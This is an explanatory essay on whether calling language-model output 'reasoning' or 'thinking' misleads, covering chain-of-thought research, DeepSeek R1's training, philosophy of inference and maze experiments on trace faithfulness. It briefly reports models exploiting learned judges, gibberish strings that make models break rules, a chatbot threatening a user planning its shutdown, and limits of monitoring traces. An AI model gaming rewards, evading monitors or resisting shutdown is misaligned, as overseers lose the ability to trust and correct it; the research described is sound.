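# Do the words "reasoning" and "thinking" mislead us about what language models are and what they will do?

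## What do "reasoning" and "thinking" name in a language model?

"Reasoning" and "thinking" are the usual words for the working that many language models now write out, sometimes for pages, before they answer a question. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing writing. Most then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The companies that sell these systems say that they reason. Critics say that the word misdescribes them and leads people to expect a machine that behaves like a person. The two sides disagree partly because they use the words for different things.

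### One sum, done twice

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Separate software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model was asked how many apples are left, after being shown a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solved problem gave only its answer, the model's output was 27, which is wrong. With the working included, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

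In the version that went wrong, the model had to do both the subtraction and the addition internally, without writing anything in between. In the other version, it wrote the token "3", which became part of the input to every later run, so only 3 + 6 was left to do. Text like this, written before the final answer, is called a trace. Li (2025), in *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless*, expresses the difference in symbols. A model that answers at once aims for the most probable answer given the problem, P(answer | problem). A model that writes a trace first aims for the most probable trace and answer together, P(trace, answer | problem), which by the chain rule of probability equals P(trace | problem) × P(answer | problem, trace). These formulas don't establish whether the written steps are the ones that determined the answer.

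A trace also gives the model more computation, since every extra token is another run of the model. Wei and colleagues checked whether that alone explained the gain. They had a Google model produce a row of dots in place of the working, and its accuracy stayed about where it was without any working. Putting the working after the answer did not help either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that other researchers later got dots to help under some conditions, so the result does not hold for every model. Only models of around 100 billion parameters gained from writing out the working, while smaller ones produced fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them.

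### Where the words came from

Nye and colleagues had earlier given such intermediate working a more modest name, "scratchpad", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues conceded that their model's output looked like a solution and could be called one. They preferred "chain of thought" because it better conveyed that the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process", and because solutions usually come after the answer. The name therefore began as a comparison with a person doing sums, and they left open what computation inside the model supports an answer. Their title made the stronger claim that prompting "elicits reasoning". A few months later, Kojima (2022) called the models themselves reasoners in the title *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The paper showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough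 to raise scores on tests of arithmetic and logic, without solved examples.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what the industry calls reasoning models, which produce a long trace without being prompted to. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compared o1 with a human who thinks for a long time before responding to a hard question, and OpenAI also wrote that o1 "thinks before it answers". The announcement reports that accuracy rose with "time spent thinking", which it explains in brackets as test-time compute, the amount of computation used to answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), written the same day, kept "reasoning" in quotation marks, a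 habit that Quanta Magazine's writer describes as more common in 2024 than now.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). By then the words "reasoning" and "thinking" had become part of the training itself. For the first version, DeepSeek put each training question in a template in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", with the trace enclosed in tags labelled "think".

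Developers have since made thinking a product setting that customers can turn up or down. They charge for it by the token, so "thinking" on a bill means an amount of text. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a paper against calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking", points out that customers pay for these tokens even when they never see them.

### How developers train a reasoning model

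DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version that preceded R1, from a model that had only learned to predict text. For each question in mathematics, programming, science or logic, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 outputs from the model, each a trace followed by an answer. They then checked the answers by a fixed rule. For mathematics, they compared the final number or expression with a reference, and for code, they ran the program on test cases. They left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine. They also avoided using another neural network as the judge because they had found that a model under long training learns to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

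A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method then scored each output against the other 15:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs end in the right number. The average reward is 0.25, so each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An update to the parameters then makes the right outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they score the same, so the question provides no information about which outputs to make more probable. This adjustment of a program by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

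The score applies to the whole output but depends only on the final answer. A trace with a serious mistake in the middle still earns full reward if the answer is right, and a careful trace earns none if a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues say that training typically puts no direct pressure on the trace and doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Traces grew much longer during R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted this as the model learning to use more "thinking time", but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that spreading one reward evenly over all the tokens favours long traces anyway.

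DeepSeek's account lists several exceptions to the rule. R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its trace between the right tags, weighted equally with the reward for a right answer. Because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, R1 earned a further reward for keeping its trace in one language, which made the text easier to read but the results slightly worse. A separate safety check on R1 covered the trace as well as the answer.

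R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun at all in its reasoning traces. For R1, human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational, first-person style, another model imitated their examples, and the developers trained R1 on the result before reinforcement learning began. In an appendix, the developers write that they did this mainly for the product, because users find such traces more engaging. They also warn that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust", and say that it mostly reflects their own engineering and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. In the main text, they are less cautious, and present a passage where R1-Zero breaks off with "Wait, wait" and announces an "aha moment" as a display of the power and beauty of reinforcement learning. No annotator wrote that passage, but the model's original training text contained a lot of written-out reasoning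 that it could draw on.

### The text, the computation and the thinker

DeepSeek lets users read R1's traces, but the largest American developers do not. When OpenAI launched o1, it decided to hide the raw trace and show a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and wanting to monitor traces for signs of manipulation. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model isn't trained to make its trace please anyone, and that such a trace may not be fit to show. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. The summary is easy to mistake for the trace itself. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck then told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, but it had actually released a summary that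 two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

"Reasoning" may describe a text, but even then we have to ask which text. Li uses the word only in this sense, to mean that a model produces more tokens before its answer, and "nothing more is promised". In that sense, the claim that models reason is true but not very interesting.

The word may also describe the computation inside the model, the arithmetic that turns an input into probabilities for the next token. This computation happens whether or not the model writes a trace. The model that answered "27 apples" was computing too, and a model that gives a correct answer at once may have done something that deserves to be called reasoning without writing any of it down.

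The word may also describe the whole system as a thinker. The system here includes the chat window, the "I" of the replies and often a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it repeatedly. Bubeck used the word this way when he told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would."

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A nonsensical trace does not prove that the computation behind it was nonsense. A system's proofs may be sound because of the software around the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their objection to raw traces and whether these lead to the answer in a logical way. They set aside the question of "human-like reasoning" as too hard to define precisely.

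### Wishful mnemonics

Complaints about such words go back half a century. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of his colleagues in AI, and of himself, for naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that a wishful mnemonic names a thing after what one would like the program to do, rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's warning that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested renaming the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

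The test puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the name, but the name may still be right, since a program renamed G0034 might still pass. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) applies McDermott's warning to "reasoning" and "chain of thought". The warning also closely fits DeepSeek's "think" tag, which is a label inside a program. The name of McDermott's 1976 loop had no effect on how it ran, but a language model takes words as input, and Kojima found that using the word "think" in the right sentence changes the output. This makes the word useful to engineers, but it isn't evidence that the model thinks.

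Good scores don't settle by themselves whether a model reasons. Mitchell observes that researchers also name tests after the skill they hope to measure, and that a program can often score well through statistical shortcuts. Someone who takes a high score on a "reasoning benchmark" as evidence of reasoning may therefore still be assuming that the model reasons.

### Ways for a word to mislead

The plainest way a word can mislead is by being false of what it describes. "Reasoning" is false of language models if reasoning requires something they lack. To find out whether it does, we need to say what reasoning requires and examine the models.

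A true statement can also mislead by inviting a false conclusion. OpenAI reported that o1 scored higher than experts with doctorates on a set of questions in physics, biology and chemistry. It added that this did not make the model more capable than such a person "in all respects", evidently because it expected readers to draw that conclusion. Saying that a model "reasons" may mislead in the same way. Even if the word correctly describes how the model handled one problem, it may lead readers to assume that the model will handle the next one sensibly, or notice when a problem is beyond its ability.

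The remaining complaint is that people who hear that a system "thinks" may use worse judgment, by accepting a wrong answer or failing to check one. DeepSeek's remark about unwarranted trust is a guess of this kind, and so is Mitchell's suggestion that the shorthand unconsciously shapes how experts see their own systems. Confirming either guess requires studies of people, not of the model's internals. A loose term may also be harmless. Quanta Magazine's writer ends by comparing AI "reasoning" to "horsepower", a term people use without believing that engines contain horses.

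The larger charge against the vocabulary is that it encourages a chain of inference. The model reasons, so it thinks; what thinks has aims and pursues them, so the model is an agent, or is about to become one; and such an agent begins to matter when it can act in the world as a person does. Bender and Inie object to the early part of the chain when they criticise words for cognition alongside phrases that put the system "in the driver's seat". The last step can mislead people who believe the agent is nearly here into expecting upheaval on the day it arrives, and people who believe it is far off into expecting little to change until then.

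Each step could fail while the others hold. A program might reason, in a legitimate sense of the word, and have no aims. It might also change a field of science without anyone wanting to say it thinks. Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. It relies on complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and biologists use it because its predictions are good.

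## What would a model have to do to count as reasoning?

Suppose someone tells a language model that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, and the model replies that A is taller than C. A child who gave that answer would get credit for working it out. Whether the model deserves the same credit depends on what reasoning is, which philosophers debated long before language models existed.

### Steps that support a conclusion

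On a functional account, a system reasons when it reaches a conclusion through steps that support it. This sets a logical condition, that the premises support the conclusion, and a causal one, that the system reaches the conclusion because of them. The logic is simple for a relation like "taller than", which is transitive, meaning that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. "Has beaten at chess" is not transitive, because A may have beaten B, and B may have beaten C, even if A has never beaten C.

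The causal part is harder to establish, because very different mechanisms can produce the same reply. A program could store the answers. If single letters serve as names, there are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to fill the three places, so a table with that many entries would cover them all but have no entry for Anna, Bashir and Carol. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes a giant table of memorised sums, which is not competent at adding, from a network that has learned a general procedure, which may be competent even if no human adds that way. The functional account therefore also requires that the model use both premises to put the three people in order. A model that does this should also cope with new names and with "shorter" in place of "taller", and should draw no such conclusion about chess.

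The best argument for this account is that it explains why we can rely on reasoning. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, says that we can trust one because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the logical structure of the problem. We don't have to decide whether it has a mind before we trust it. The account has more trouble with bad reasoning. Someone who concludes that A would certainly beat C at chess because A beat B and B beat C has reasoned, though badly, and her steps do not support her conclusion. A defender can say that the steps need only come from a procedure that usually works, but then has to say how often it must work.

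### Implication, inference and the tortoise

The three sentences about height are logically related whether or not anyone thinks about them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman called that relation implication and distinguished it from inference, in which a person changes what she believes. Implication alone does not determine how her beliefs should change. Someone who believes both premises but then sees A and C side by side, with C plainly taller, should give up a premise rather than accept the conclusion.

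By this standard, producing the implied sentence is not enough to count as inference. The model would also need something that works as a belief, which it revises when evidence contradicts it. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any revision would have to occur in the text of the conversation and in what the model computes from it. One could test for this by telling the model that a tape measure shows C to be taller than A, and seeing whether it withdraws its conclusion and questions a premise.

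Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from Harman's idea of a reasoned change in view. In his example, a person wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and picks her shoes accordingly. Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition to distinguish such an inference from one belief merely causing another. As Hlobil quotes it in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that.

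A case of hypnosis shows why the condition is appealing. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman believe that A is taller than C whenever she hears the two premises. The premises cause and support her belief, but she has not worked anything out. The condition explains what is missing. The bad reasoner also meets the condition, because she takes the chess results to support her conclusion even though they don't.

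It is hard to say what this "taking" is. Suppose a reasoner infers Z from premises 1 and 2. If taking the premises to support Z means having another belief, it is presumably belief 3, that if 1 and 2 are true then Z is true. But belief 3 is then part of what supports Z, so she must take 1, 2 and 3 together to support it. That requires belief 4, which requires belief 5, and so on, so she never gets to Z. Lewis Carroll set out this regress in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Saying that she follows a rule instead doesn't help much, because she would seemingly have to infer that the rule applies to her case.

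*Inference without Regress* replies that the reasoner needs no extra belief. If she understands the premises and the conclusion well enough, she sees that the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Some other philosophers say that drawing the conclusion is itself taking the premises to support it, so nothing has to come first. Others say that a rule built into the thinker's cognitive architecture is enough for an implicit taking. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that moving the process below conscious thought doesn't stop the regress while the taking condition stands, and advises dropping the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would also drop it, arguing that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

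Whether a language model counts as reasoning depends heavily on which reply we accept. If built-in rules are enough, training could have given the model what it needs. If understanding is required, we have to ask whether the model understands, which is also disputed. On Boghossian's own version, the model would have to believe the two premises, take them to support the conclusion, and produce its answer because it took them that way. Writing "because" in the trace is not enough unless the trace reflects what produced the answer, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

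Boghossian also limits his account of inference to conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person, including quick cases like the one about the rain. He follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in separating fast, automatic mental processes from slow, effortful ones, and he calls both reasoning. A model that fails his condition could still reason in this wider sense, which he sets aside.

### Reasons as a way of predicting

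We can take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards a system without examining its internal workings. Shanahan quotes Dennett's definition of the stance as interpreting an entity's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent". A chess player does this when she expects a computer to save its queen because it "wants" to win. In Dennett's view, if attributing beliefs and reasons to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and well, there is no further question of whether it really has them.

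The relevant fact about the model would be a record of successful predictions made by assuming that it reasons. For example, someone who assumes that the model works out people's heights from what it is told should be able to predict its replies about ten people described in scrambled order, and do so better than someone who assumes that it only repeats familiar phrases. Her predictions may be good for ten people and poor for two hundred, in which case describing the model as reasoning is useful only for shorter lists.

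One objection is that this counts far too many things as reasoners. Shanahan gives the example of people saying that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park. He considers such talk harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to get it right next time. A defender of Dennett can answer that a wrong map position explains everything the phone does, so saying that it thinks adds nothing. No comparably simple description of a language model would let a person predict its replies. "It predicts the next token" is accurate, but we can't use it to work out what the model will say about A and C.

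### Zombie reasoning

*Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, by Lowe, argues that AI systems only do "zombie reasoning". They produce the outputs that a reasoning person would produce, without the consciousness that she thinks the ordinary word requires. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. Lowe asks readers to imagine that an evil scientist switches off their self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates their brain until it delivers a neat set of conclusions. Few would say afterwards that they had been reasoning. She also argues that if a person reasons about whether to kill someone and then does it, we can hold that person guilty in a way that we could never hold a thing that doesn't reason.

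Lowe also gives everyday examples of automatic behaviour, such as the knee-jerk reflex. A reader replied beneath the essay that these examples don't show that self-awareness is what's missing. A knee jerk also involves no inference or planning towards a goal, and that may be why we don't call it reasoning. The reader also noted that we can't inspect other people's experience. If zombies are conceivable, everyone else might be one, yet we correctly say that other people reason, and we judge this by what they say and do. Reasoning is also only loosely linked to blame, since children often respond to reasons but we blame them less than adults.

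On Lowe's account, a model would have to be conscious to count as reasoning. No reply about A, B and C could show that it is conscious, because a zombie by definition gives the same replies as a conscious reasoner. Her view therefore gives no reason to expect models to fail at difficult problems, and she says that their outputs are improving extremely quickly.

### Shanahan's caution

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, distinguishes the bare model from the system developers build around it. In his view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into the bare model is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. He concludes in a 2022 paper that a simple chatbot does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it cannot check its words against the world.

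Shanahan found reasoning "harder to settle", because logic does not depend on content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle may be. So never having seen anyone doesn't disqualify a model from reasoning about height. But he worried about whether we could trust its reasoning. A model that writes out an argument in response to a clever prompt is imitating well-formed arguments, and nothing guarantees that the result is valid. To trust it fully, he wrote, we would have to take the model apart and find a mechanism that follows the logic.

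Another way to get reasoning is to build software around the model. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, Shanahan describes a method from research led by Toni Creswell. It splits a problem into steps and has language models solve each one separately, so that the whole process follows the logic of the problem. The reasoning we can vouch for then belongs to the system rather than to the model by itself.

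Shanahan wrote the 2022 paper before reasoning models appeared. He argued that a model further trained on human preferences is still a model of human text, only "slightly skewed". That is harder to say of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was further trained with rewards set by a fixed rule instead of by people's preferences. His point about trust still applies, because rewarding a model for right answers does not guarantee that its steps are valid.

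In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he did not mean that language models are mere predictors and so cannot have beliefs, as some readers thought, and he regrets some of his wording. He follows the later Wittgenstein in asking how people use words, or should use them. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for a model, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. People normally use the word for creatures that can find things out and adjust accordingly. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a plain chatbot cannot. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers give models access to images and web pages, the ability to run code and finally a robot body.

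This matters for reasoning if inference is a change in belief, as Harman and Boghossian hold. A robot that concludes that A is taller than C, then looks at both and corrects itself, meets more of their conditions for inference than a chatbot that can't look at them or correct itself.

Shanahan also suggests that we treat a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user who plans to shut it down is playing a familiar science fiction character, the AI under threat. The idea works better for fear than for reasoning. A system can play a frightened character without being afraid, but it can't keep playing a character who solves new problems unless something in the system solves them.

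### The whole hog

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite position, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. Anything that reliably answers questions correctly, they argue, knows things and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, and in their view actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They conclude that anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

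They say this is an argument from evidence, not a theory of what minds are made of. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken the conclusion. Likewise, imagining a machine that talks like a person but has no mind only shows that our evidence could mislead us. They estimate that people can tell things with minds from things without them with well over 99% accuracy. They give mistakes little weight as evidence against thinking, since eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that children can't think. They leave consciousness out of the book.

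How strong is the evidence? It favours the view that the model reasons to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(reply | the model reasons) ÷ P(reply | it does not)

If the alternative is a lookup table, the ratio for the question about A, B and C is about 1, because the table would also give the right reply. The ratio rises only for questions that a table or a familiar phrase could not cover. We also learned to recognise minds among people and animals, none of which learned to talk by fitting billions of sentences that people had written. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we detect only something that usually accompanies a mind. They answer that people readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. However, the author of a story normally makes clear which creatures have minds.

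One can also accept only the first part of their chain of inferences. They call someone an "atomist" who grants that the model answers questions but denies that anything else follows, and they reply that without knowledge a long run of right answers would look like a fluke. That is a good reason to infer knowledge from the answers, but a weaker reason to infer intentions and goals as well, because a system that can work out who is taller doesn't have to want anything for its answer to be more than luck.

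### Unfamiliar ways of being competent

*Going Whole Hog* also complains that philosophers have modelled their idea of a mind on human beings. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticises the book but agrees on this point. Millière and Rathkopf look for the same bias in experiments. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers often warn that a model can perform well without being competent, but they seldom consider that a competent model may perform badly.

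A model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, and this often showed a better grasp of grammar. Asking for a verdict had added a second task. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. It had to work out what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then had to get larger jars. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", without writing out any steps. A tester who allowed only a few passes would have concluded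 that the model lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system lacks a real ability if its method is unlike ours. You might picture A, B and C standing in a row, while a model might represent their order as positions along some internal dimension. If the model's method works for any three people, its difference from yours is no reason to deny that the model can do the task.

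They anticipate the objection that human thought should set the standard because it is the only undisputed example of reasoning. They agree that we have to begin with human abilities, but treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements. If an ability were defined partly by the material that carries it out in humans, no computer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant. They therefore compare procedures and ignore the material. This is a good answer to someone who insists on brain tissue or human methods, but it will not persuade Lowe, who thinks consciousness is part of what the word "reasoning" means.

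### Which disagreements are about words

Li considers the argument over "actual reasoning" meaningless without a definition. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition. A stipulated definition would not remove those disagreements. We can make more progress by setting aside the word "reasoning" and asking what the two sides still disagree about.

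Suppose researchers found a general mechanism in the model that orders people by height, but nothing that amounts to taking one claim to support another. A functionalist would say the model reasons, and Boghossian would say it does not infer in his sense. They could agree on how the model works and on every answer it will give, so their disagreement would be about which process should be called reasoning.

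Much of Shanahan's disagreement with Cappelen and Dever is over which words to use. Both sides reject the view that a language model is "just" a predictor, and expect it to be good at some things people find hard and bad at others they find easy. But Cappelen and Dever also attribute desires and goals to the model, and the disagreement is about more than words if that means the model will pursue something nobody asked for.

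The disagreement with Lowe would remain after the ban. Two people could agree on every output and every internal mechanism and still disagree about whether the model experiences anything. There is no agreed test for experience, and the answer would affect what we may owe the model or blame it for, but not what we should expect it to say about A and C.

Researchers can test whether a model works out the order or completes a familiar phrase, and the answer may vary between models and problems. They can change the names, reverse a premise, or alter the internal state that carries "B is taller than C" and see whether the reply changes. With a reasoning model, reading the trace would be enough if the trace recorded the steps that led to the answer.

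## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue in a 2026 position paper that users should not read a reasoning model's trace as an account of how the model got its answer, though that is the natural way to read it. The group ran several of the experiments it relies on.

### What the position paper argues

Training rewards right answers, which doesn't guarantee that the written steps are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model can pick up "hmm" and "wait a minute" from human writing, so these words may not indicate what they would in a person. Someone who says "aha" has usually just realised something. They point out that after a model writes "aha", its next run differs from the one before only in having one more token in its input. That is right, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "aha"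 at that point. The computation that chose the word may have detected a mistake in the lines above, and finding out would take an experiment.

In experiments where traces can be checked mechanically, correct answers often follow invalid traces, and models trained on irrelevant traces sometimes do as well as models trained on correct ones. Long traces don't reliably indicate hard problems either. Yet readers trust an answer more when they see a trace, even if the answer is wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the answer itself, or have a separate program check it, and advise against relying on traces to monitor models where safety is critical.

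They accept that a trace may make sense to a reader, and claim only that it doesn't have to, so users can't rely on it as an explanation. They exclude commands that a model sends to other software, since these must mean something to that software. They also exclude research into how the trace helps the model, and don't address whether models reason like people. A trace could therefore be essential to the model even if it is useless as an explanation.

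They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like extra text added to the user's question. For a task T, the right addition raises the chance of success:

P(model solves T, given T + added text) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

The added text doesn't have to make sense. Other researchers have found strings of gibberish that make a model break its rules when a user adds them to a request.

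### Mazes and the records of a search

R1's traces are hard to check because they run for pages in ordinary language. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a program could check every step. The models had to find a path from a start to a goal on a 30 by 30 grid where some cells were walls.

The training examples came from A*, a search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps a list of cells that it could explore from next, and gives each one a score:

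f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). Moving to (1, 4) gives g = 1 and h = 1 + 1 = 2, so f = 3. Moving to (0, 3) gives g = 1 and h = 2 + 2 = 4, so f = 5. A* explores from (1, 4) first because its score is lower, and keeps choosing the cell with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. If it prints a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, the printout is a complete record of the search.

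Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by the trace of an A* search and the correct path. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a correct path in 79.9%, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. A second model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, found a correct path in 56.2% of new grids of that kind, but nearly a fifth of those paths followed an invalid trace. Correct paths came with valid traces even less often when a model faced longer searches than it had seen in training. On the hardest set, it solved 16.2% of the mazes, and only about half of its correct paths had valid traces.

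This test is strict, since one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid. But in about 8% of the first model's responses, across five kinds of maze, the trace followed the rules of A* all the way to the goal, and the model then gave a different path as its answer.

The researchers then shuffled the records so that each training maze kept its own correct path but came with the A* search of another maze. They also repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary text, using traces written as English sentences. The table shows how often each model found a correct path on mazes like those in its training and on an unfamiliar kind with long corridors.

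| Text before the path in training | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's trace | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model did about as well when trained on traces from other mazes as when trained on the correct traces, and far better with either than with none. On the random-wall grids, accuracy was much higher with swapped traces (89.1%) than with correct ones (56.2%). When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern in the training text helps the model, regardless of what the text means.

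Further reinforcement learning, with the same group-scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1, did not make the traces more valid. The model with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% on familiar mazes but still never produced a valid trace. The random-wall model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A small model trained only on mazes may not resemble the models people use, and the results for Qwen3-8B support this objection more than Valmeekam and colleagues allow. They call the results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces took the model from 1.3% to 98.0% on familiar mazes. But training with no traces did that too. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces were worse than none on four of the five. The researchers describe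 this experiment as preliminary and suspect that Qwen3-8B had already learned to solve mazes. Even so, the content of the trace seems to have mattered in the model closer to those in everyday use.

The swapped traces show that a small model can learn to benefit from a trace without using its meaning, but they don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores the meaning of those traces. To test that, one has to change a trace and see whether the answer changes.

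### Right answers from wrong facts

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on models already trained on ordinary text. One question asks which other employer Morus Hasratyan worked for while he was at Haigazian University. The model chooses from ten statements. One says he was at the university from 1965 to 1966, and another says he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods, "during", then copies the statement about the museum. For the wrong traces, the researchers chose a false relation and an irrelevant statement but kept the museum as the answer.

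On questions of this type, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered 63.9% correctly after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after training on correct ones, and 60.3% after training without traces. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this result in their position paper, but the other results are mixed. On a set of real search-engine questions, the same model answered 26.3% correctly after training on correct traces and 20.3% after training on wrong ones. On the Hasratyan type of question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 82.0% correctly after training on correct traces and 79.3% after training on wrong ones, and it did best after training without traces.

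These questions are a weak test of whether written steps help. The scores without traces suggest that finding two overlapping dates is easy enough for a trained model to do without writing anything down. The position paper also cites an experiment in which Dacheng Li and colleagues trained models on solutions to harder problems in mathematics and coding. The models improved a good deal even when most of the calculations in the training traces were wrong.

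Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces, with 25 people rating each type. R1's traces were the best training material for most of the models, but people rated them only 3.3 out of 5 for helping readers understand why the model reached its conclusion. The short correct traces were rated 4.9 but were worse for training. So a developer who chooses traces to raise a model's scores may choose ones that people find hard to follow.

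### Trace length as a measure of effort

Companies describe a longer trace as more "thinking", which suggests that a model writes more when a problem is harder. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* by giving the small maze model 100 grids with no walls, which A* can cross with very little work. The model found a valid path in only 5 of the 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

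Palod and colleagues think the explanation is that the model had never seen an empty grid in training. On familiar mazes, ranking the problems by the length of the model's trace gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty, measured as the number of steps A* needs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. On random-wall grids, which were new to this model, it was 0.02. Valmeekam and colleagues, who report both figures, suggest that the match on familiar mazes comes from the training examples and does not show that the model adjusts its effort to the problem.

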